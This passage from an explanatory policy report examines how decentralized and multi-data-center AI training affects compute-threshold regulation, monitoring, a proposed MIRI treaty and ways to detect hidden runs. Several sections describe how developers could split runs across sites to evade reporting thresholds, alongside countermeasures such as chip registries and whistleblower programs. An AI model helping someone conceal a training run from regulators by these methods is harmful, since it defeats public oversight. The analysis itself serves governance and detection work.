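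Federal policy could override both laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. This section describes the state laws as signed or agreed in 2025, and later amendments, court rulings or an act of Congress may have changed them.

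### A federal rule that depended on location

An earlier federal rule would have missed decentralized training almost by definition. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to report having a large computing cluster.

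A cluster was reportable only if its machines were in one data center, were connected by a network carrying more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. INTELLECT-1 met none of these conditions. It used at most 112 chips, spread across several countries and connected by links of up to 4 gigabits per second.

The size condition alone would have excluded every decentralized run so far. Even a network of a million chips would not have been a reportable cluster if its machines were in different places. The rule on models had no location condition, so a company that trained a large enough model over the internet would still have had to report it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any decentralized run came close to either threshold.

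### Do compute thresholds still work?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued after the veto of SB 1047 that decentralized training is one of several developments that will make compute thresholds obsolete. His article in Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, uses "decentralized" for any training across several data centers, including a single company's.

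Part of the argument against compute thresholds applies regardless of location. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If lawmakers raise it to spare them, it misses efficient models that do as much with less compute. Ball points out that 18 months after the release of GPT-4, models with 8 billion parameters could match it on important tests. Training compute also doesn't capture the better results that reasoning models get by computing for longer when they answer. Ball thought OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a bill meant for the next generation of advanced models.

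Decentralized training could also make it possible to hide a run's size. Ball's main example is a "know your customer" rule, under which a data center must identify any customer who rents enough computing to train a large model. The rule has to set a threshold, so anyone who wants to avoid it can rent less than that amount from each of several data centers. Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional that as few as three or four might be enough. He was not very worried that the leading companies would try this, but thought someone else might. He also acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether training would work across data centers with different owners. INTELLECT-1 showed soon afterward that it could, at least for a small model.

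Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that a threshold is only a first filter. The European Commission likewise calls training compute an imperfect proxy, and EU law can correct for this in both directions. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can impose the same duties on the provider of a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model.

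The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission must also adjust the threshold itself when technological progress makes this necessary. These provisions answer much of Ball's complaint about cheap computing and efficient models if the Commission acts quickly enough, which for an open model means before people have downloaded the weights.

The EU and California set their thresholds by the total computing used to train a model, so a developer can't lawfully avoid those rules by splitting a run among several companies' data centers. It would have to hide the run or lie about its size. Splitting a run would, however, make it easy to get around a limit on how much computing one data center can sell to one customer.

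If a run is hidden, neither the filter nor the power to impose duties on smaller models helps, because the regulator doesn't know there is a model to examine. This is hardly a worry with open runs.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies talking to the government, and objects mainly to building lasting rules on them. He wants governments to assume they don't control AI and to prepare institutions that can cope with its spread. Kryś and colleagues, who favor compute governance more than he does, also call for more research on how society can withstand the spread of powerful AI.

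## Company runs across several data centers: are they harder to monitor?

The leading AI companies split training runs among data centers because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. This is distributed training, because one known company coordinates the whole run. Ball worried about a different case, in which developers might split a run to avoid attention.

### Why companies spread out

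The largest AI data center by power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI, its computers draw 1,037 megawatts, enough to power a city like San Diego. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projects that training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and explains why a single site that size would be hard to build. US grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests of 200 megawatts or more, and utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Local opposition is another obstacle. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is a Fight Over Who Owns the Compute* (2026), which reads as an opinion article, counts at least 75 blocked or delayed US projects in the first quarter of 2026.

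Even so, single sites are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. At that pace, the largest site would reach 10 gigawatts around 2029.

### What companies have disclosed

Companies have published few details about these runs. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centers. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the sites used for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 are not public. According to Epoch AI, Google split the work for Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

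Microsoft has been the most open about its plans. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two "Fairwater" data centers designed to work on the same training job. They are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Neither Microsoft article names a model that both sites trained together. OpenAI says it trains its leading models on Fairwater machines and at a site in Abilene, Texas, but it doesn't say whether any single run has used both.

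The equipment became more widely available in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* reports that Google introduced Virgo, a network meant to make a whole campus work as one system. Smaller companies can link sites too. The network supplier DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two data centers of the cloud company WhiteFiber, 52 miles apart, into one cluster.

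### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run to find out whether distance between data centers would be a serious obstacle. The data centers would sit next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable would connect them. Together they would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is 5,000 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

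The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange after every step. The timing works out as follows:

1. Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each update can take about 4.8 seconds.
2. Epoch AI allows roughly 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange between sites.
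3. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber.
4. The gradient contains 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, about 1.15 petabits in all. At 6 petabits per second, sending it takes about 190 milliseconds.

The total of about 215 milliseconds is within the limit. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most five extra days.

A connection of 6 petabits per second is 30 times as fast as MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it costs little compared with the data centers:

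| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Fiber and its installation | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 0.5% to the cost of construction, but the estimate seems to leave out the transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light. The network would need about 345,000 transceivers, each carrying 800 gigabits per second. If they cost $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, or 4% of the construction cost, so the network would still be a minor expense.

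Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, because a run across several states has more points of failure and needs permits from more authorities, and future training methods might require closer connections. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several sites only above about 10 gigawatts. Microsoft has linked its sites well below that threshold, since Fairwater Atlanta draws only 636 megawatts.

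### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Epoch AI's example, every site waits for all the others at each step, so one failure can hold up the whole run. The original DiLoCo made the exchanges rarer, but the sites still had to wait for each other. In April 2026, Google published a version that removes most of the waiting. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

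1. Each group of machines, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model at its own speed.
2. The system divides the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, a central program called the syncer collects one fragment from the learners that are ready.
3. The syncer can proceed with a single learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time.
4. It merges the copies of the fragment, giving more weight to learners that have done more work. A learner that processes half as many tokens as another in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the other's weight.
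5. The learners keep training while the syncer sends back the result. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from a working one and rejoins.

The researchers tested the system's resilience by simulating failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed about once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system was doing useful work 88% of the time. The figure for a conventional system was 58% if it could continue without the failed machines and 27% if it could not. Google DeepMind's summary of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) includes only the 27% figure, although 58% is the fairer comparison. The models scored almost the same on standard tests, averaging 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the conventional one.

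Another experiment mixed two generations of Google's chips. When the syncer waited for every learner, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When it didn't wait at all, that figure rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A brief wait kept the machines fully busy and raised the score to 37.0.

The system can also use spare chips that are available for only part of a run. In one test, the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 for part of the training, which cut the total time by 38%. The conventional method cut the time by 20% with the same extra chips.

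The most realistic test trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved the extra bandwidth that conventional training needs. More usefully, the run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center.

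The new method matters for monitoring because the sites exchange so little data. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centers and five-second steps, it needed 0.17 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. If traffic grows in proportion to model size, Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need roughly 2.5 terabits per second instead of 6,000. One pair of optical fibers can carry about 51 terabits per second. Nobody has tested the method on a model close to that size, but if it works, a company could link its sites without laying new cable.

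### Large sites are still visible

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure data centers from public evidence. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have cooling equipment outside the building. The researchers count the fans in satellite images to estimate the site's cooling capacity, then its power and computing capacity. For one building at Google's Omaha site, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Permits for backup generators provide another check.

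Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites, which it estimates have about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. It misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans. A government could do better by requiring electricity companies and data center owners to hand over their records.

All 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would draw at least 300 megawatts, so splitting the run would not hide any of them from satellites. Runs near today's legal thresholds are much smaller. With the same chips, a site would need only about 2 megawatts to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or about 20 megawatts to reach California's 10^26. Satellite images are useful mainly for monitoring the largest runs.

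### A site's size no longer limits the run

Satellite images don't show which sites are working together. If a run takes place at a single site, the site's computing capacity sets an upper limit on the size of the run, but the actual run may be far smaller. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculates that Fairwater Atlanta alone could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs in a month.

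When several sites share a run, the computing capacity of one site no longer sets even an upper limit on the run's size. An observer who assumed that each site in Epoch AI's example was training its own model would expect 23 runs of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP each, instead of one run 23 times as large.

The remaining upper limit is all the computing the developer can use, which is hard to estimate from outside. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says OpenAI rents its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a site's owner is often not the model's developer. OpenAI's total capacity is known only because the company disclosed it. Google and Meta own their chips but also use them for other purposes, and Epoch AI can't tell whether their leading AI labs use even half of them.

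A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records to find out how large a run was. Software like Decoupled DiLoCo could make those records more useful. Its syncer logs how many tokens each learner processed, when learners failed and how their updates were combined. With this log, engineers can replay the run and get exactly the same weights, whereas Nous could not get an exact match when it repeated a training step. An inspector could add up the tokens and repeat part of the run as a check. A company could still falsify the log, but the false version would have to be consistent with both the weights and the sites' electricity use.

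The company can still stop the whole run. But a local authority that closed one site might only slow the run, because the system is designed to continue when a learner drops out.

### Is this a problem for policy yet?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments can cope with company runs spread across several data centers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication that fears about losing track of these runs were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even across several sites, and governments could track how many chips these companies buy, wherever they install them. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power and could share that information, which would help catch anyone who split a run among several providers.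 The article adds that large data centers and the fiber projects needed to connect them would be hard to keep secret.

The ownership argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on where the chips are or how they communicate. The fiber argument has weakened because Decoupled DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth. Even a faster network may not require much visible construction. Microsoft built part of its AI network from cables it already owned, and Kryś and colleagues point to large amounts of unused fiber across the United States.

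Transformer qualifies its argument for reinforcement learning, which requires fewer exchanges between chips and might eventually need neither large sites nor major fiber projects. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that this was highly uncertain. INTELLECT-2 supports the concern on a small scale, because outside machines did most of its computing. A large company could generate practice answers at any site with spare chips. Generating them is much the same work as answering customers' questions, so an outsider would struggle to distinguish the two by a site's power use.

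### What a reporting rule must count

A rule based on individual buildings would not reveal the total size of a distributed run, even if every company obeyed it. In Epoch AI's example, each of the 23 sites would have been a reportable cluster under Executive Order 14110, but none of the reports would have given the total computing used for the model.

A reporting rule should therefore count the whole run, as EU and California law do. It could require the developer to state the total computing used, including what went into generating practice answers, and to list each site's share. Decoupled DiLoCo allows sites to join or leave during training, so the developer would need to update the report when that happened.

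Data center owners could separately report to a regulator how much computing they supplied to each large customer. If OpenAI trained a model at both Microsoft's and Oracle's sites, neither owner would necessarily know the size of the run, but the regulator could add their figures to find how much computing OpenAI had to account for.

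## A proposed international limit: finding undeclared distributed training

A rule that counts a company's whole training run still depends on the company to report it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty also meant to deal with developers who report nothing. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt large-scale AI training, possibly for decades, until researchers had solved the main safety problems. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement today.

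### What the agreement would restrict

The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect.

Before starting a monitored run, the developer would give the coalition's technical body the code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the training site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for checkpoints and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

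The agreement would also require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's. Executive Order 14110 required reports only for clusters of about 100,000 H100s.

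The hardware limit is so low because of the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s, calculating with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. To reach the banned level, they would need:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

An unregistered cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitored level in a week, but would take impractically long to reach the banned level. The table gives the times for other sizes and the date by which Scher and colleagues want all clusters above that size registered.

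| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

This timetable comes from an appendix and conflicts with the agreement itself, which gives countries only 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. The longer period seems more realistic because Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

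### What it would mean for the open runs

Most of the large open runs fall in the monitored band. Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B all used between 3 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Consilience would have been illegal if Nous had trained it on the planned 20 trillion tokens. Reliquary's reinforcement learning, at about 10^21 FLOP, would have needed no approval.

The agreement would probably end such runs even though it doesn't ban training on that scale. It counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together," wherever they are. INTELLECT-1's servers had eight H100s each, but together they would have counted as a cluster of up to 112. Pluralis-8B's machines averaged about 9 × 10^15 operations per second, more than half the theoretical speed of 16 H100s. Since chips rarely work near their theoretical speed, that network was almost certainly above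 the limit too. In the Covenant-72B run, a single contributor's server would have exceeded the limit, because eight B200s have about as much computing power as 18 H100s.

All these machines would have to move into registered facilities, and inspectors would have to be present at the training sites. Prime Intellect could perhaps have arranged this with thirty known providers, but Covenant AI could not have done it for contributors it knew only by an ID. The approved list could be a further obstacle, because MIRI says the agreement would restrict research on distributed and decentralized training.

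### Splitting a run to avoid notice

Compute structuring means splitting a training run among groups of chips that are each too small to report. The name comes from the banking crime of splitting a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report that American banks must file on deposits above $10,000. The agreement's definition of a cluster already makes compute structuring illegal, but the ban is of little use if nobody can find the chips.

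For *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman built a simulator to assess how serious this problem is. The paper concludes that a determined developer could exceed every current or proposed compute threshold by using hardware in groups too small to register, though at considerable extra cost.

The main uncertainty comes from how far the simulator extrapolates. Rahman based the simulator's central assumptions on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies training together. The simulated runs involve models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The evidence is strongest for the agreement's own limit, because Covenant-72B reached about half of 10^24 FLOP over the internet, and much weaker for California's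 threshold, which is far higher.

A hidden run might use the same training methods as a livestreamed one, but an overseer would first have to discover that it exists. Although Nous's viewers had to take some details on trust, they knew that a run was taking place and who had organized it. A hidden run also has to keep everyone who works on it quiet, whereas an open run has to attract strangers.

Open runs help overseers by showing what the methods can do. For example, Rahman changed one of the simulator's main settings after Covenant AI published its results. The agreement's restrictions on research would cut off much of this information.

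### What could reveal a hidden run

Satellites can find the largest data centers, but Scher and colleagues consider satellites only somewhat useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips and no use for clusters of 100. They rate electricity records as useful only for sites of 10,000 chips or more. To find smaller clusters, investigators would depend on sales records and on people who know where the chips are. For a country searching its own territory for clusters of about 16 chips, Scher and colleagues have the most confidence in mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

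Rahman rates several measures against distributed training in particular. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried these measures against a real hidden run.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
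| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two.

### Registering chips and checking their location

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each owner from manufacture to destruction. Ansari compares this to how nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. A registry is feasible because so few factories make these chips. It is especially useful against distributed training, which wastes some computing power and so needs more chips than a centralized run of the same quality.

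Location checks would show whether a chip is where the registry lists it. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The delay sets a maximum distance between the two, because no signal travels faster than light. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, since light covers 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that H100s already contain secure hardware that could answer the questions.

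Chips already sold are the main weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a new registry would have no record of their locations. Existing chips would also need a software update before they could respond to location checks, and their owners could refuse to install it. Rahman points out that if many registered chips stopped responding, that would alert the authorities.

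Chip makers, dealers and owners would do most of the paperwork. Political resistance could be greater than Rahman's "low" rating suggests. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist controls built into the hardware, particularly if another government could use them to switch the chips off.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

A hidden network needs people to buy, install and repair its machines, and any of them could report it. Scher and colleagues would void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, ban retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rahman would also offer rewards, modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill to create a similar program for chip smuggling.

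The number of people involved makes a big difference. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is:

1 − 0.99^n

That is about 18% for a team of 20 and 95% for 300 people. Real people don't decide independently, and a careful organizer would choose loyal staff, so the true figures could be much lower. But a network with many sites needs more staff than a single building. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies heavily on this point and assumes tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, assumes far fewer sites, which weakens the argument somewhat.

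Whistleblower programs need no new technology and hardly affect anyone else. They are least effective against governments, which can threaten their staff and keep them from leaving the country. Scher and colleagues also warn that a country might see payments to whistleblowers as bribes for its citizens to betray it.

### Counting memory as well as computing power

The agreement's first version measured clusters only by computing power. But the size of the model that a cluster can train depends largely on its memory, and clusters with the same computing power can have very different amounts of memory. Rahman therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A cluster that exceeds either limit would have to register. Scher and colleagues have since added the memory limit to their definition.

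The change requires no new equipment. Rahman calculates that it would force a hidden run to use about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose it. The effect on cost is less clear, but neither of two estimates is high enough to stop a rich developer. MIRI's April post says the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman's paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

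Rahman expects the limit to have little effect on other users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. This reasoning is already becoming outdated, since a server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes and its owner would have to register it. It is unclear whether the limit covers gaming cards. The agreement counts all "accelerator memory," but Rahman's proposal concerns the high-bandwidth memory in data-center chips and is meant to exclude computers that render films.

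### Inspecting sites at short notice

Under the agreement, any member country with credible information about a suspicious site could request an inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, at 18 a year.

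Inspections also need no new technology, but inspectors would first need a tip or a gap in the sales records to know where to look. One successful inspection might expose the rest of the network. Rahman recommends inspecting several suspected sites at the same time, because newer training software can keep running after losing some of its machines.

The approval process has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Every inspection needs the unanimous agreement of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first would consist only of those two countries. A refusal would still be informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Scher and colleagues also expect both countries to keep using their own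 intelligence services.

For the owner of an inspected site, the main drawback is the risk of exposing trade secrets. To limit this risk, the agreement lets the inspected country approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

### Following the money

Large purchases of chips leave invoices, bank transfers and customs records. Investigators could look for a buyer whose orders are each unremarkable but add up to a large cluster, much as banks look for deposits split up to avoid reporting rules. Ansari reports that analysts can already use trade data to spot unusual flows of chips through third countries.

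Investigators would need access to companies' financial records, so the burden would fall on chip dealers and their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Rahman thinks private companies in market economies would struggle to hide purchases on the scale of a frontier run. But a run just above the agreement's limit would cost far less and be easier to miss. A government could also pay for its chips from a secret budget.

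### Checking who rents computing power

A developer can also rent chips, in which case the cloud company can best see what is happening. A "know your customer" rule like the one Ball discussed would require the company to find out who owns the customer's business and what the computing is for. The company could add up the hours each customer uses and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours, so the company could investigate at half that figure without looking at the customer's code or data.

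Providers already collect most of this information for billing, and they can often tell training apart from other work. Ansari cites software that did so with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to fool it. Unless providers share their records, developers could still use the loophole Ball described and divide the work among several of them. Sharing would give competitors and governments a detailed picture of what companies do with their computers. Customer checks also don't cover chips that a developer owns.

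The United States introduced a rule of this kind on November 19, 2026. Its export controls had kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could still rent them in other countries. A supplier now needs a license to send such chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the center will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is about 760 H100s at 15,824 units each.

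The limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing or workloads, unlike the cluster rule in Executive Order 14110. If data centers belonging to different companies count as linked whenever one customer uses them together, the owners will need information about each other's customers that they normally don't have.

Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers are from the listed countries. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), says that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Companies that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a license. Another law firm, WilmerHale, doubts that the Commerce Department has the legal power to impose all these rules. Its *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced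 AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

The rule restricts who can use the chips and sets no limit on how much compute goes into a model. Its threshold is nearly 50 times the agreement's. But the records it requires would be useful to anyone looking for a divided run.

### Watching the registered chips

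Even a complete registry would only show where the chips are. Their owners could still use them for an undeclared run, so inspectors would need a way to check what each registered cluster was doing. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips that record their work, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors could compare these measurements with the declared work and rerun part of that work. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

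The layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware measures and similarly found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. For example, a reliable counter of operations inside each chip might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough.

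Baker and colleagues also designed their checks for thousands of chips working for months, including chips spread over many places under one organization's control. A large hidden network would be within that scope, but a single cluster of 20 chips would not. The agreement would thus require countries to find and monitor clusters far smaller than those covered by the most detailed verification study.

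### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is misconceived. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* argues that AI is a general function of networked computers and can't be separated from them. Networked computing consists of data, computing power, networks and software. The paper examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require control of all four elements, or "total control of distributed computing." Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) adds that such control would harm free expression, competition and innovation, and that no state has the authority to impose it worldwide. Mueller would regulate particular uses of AI instead.

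The agreement supports part of this objection because it covers all four of Mueller's elements. It began as a limit on computing power, but it also has inspectors examine training data, restricts which software techniques developers may use, and allows limits on the connections between chips.

Supporters of compute governance reply that they want to control only a small part of the world's computing. AI chips differ visibly from ordinary ones, and few companies make them. The agreement would leave anyone with fewer than 16 H100s alone unless they joined their chips to a larger network. Baker and colleagues set their much higher limit partly to avoid intruding on small users. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments have to act before a dangerous model exists, because controlling its use afterward would be harder and more invasive. Rules on particular uses would do little about a hidden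 developer, who may never offer a product for a regulator to examine.

The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner this reply stops being convincing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They agree with Mueller that monitoring people's home computers would be wrong. This is one reason they want to restrict research, because the limit can stay where it is if methods stop improving.

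Mueller's objection is therefore weak against a rule that covers only clusters of thousands of chips, because such a rule exempts nearly everyone's computers. It is much stronger against the agreement, because if the research restrictions failed, governments would soon have to choose between giving up the limit and monitoring ordinary computers.
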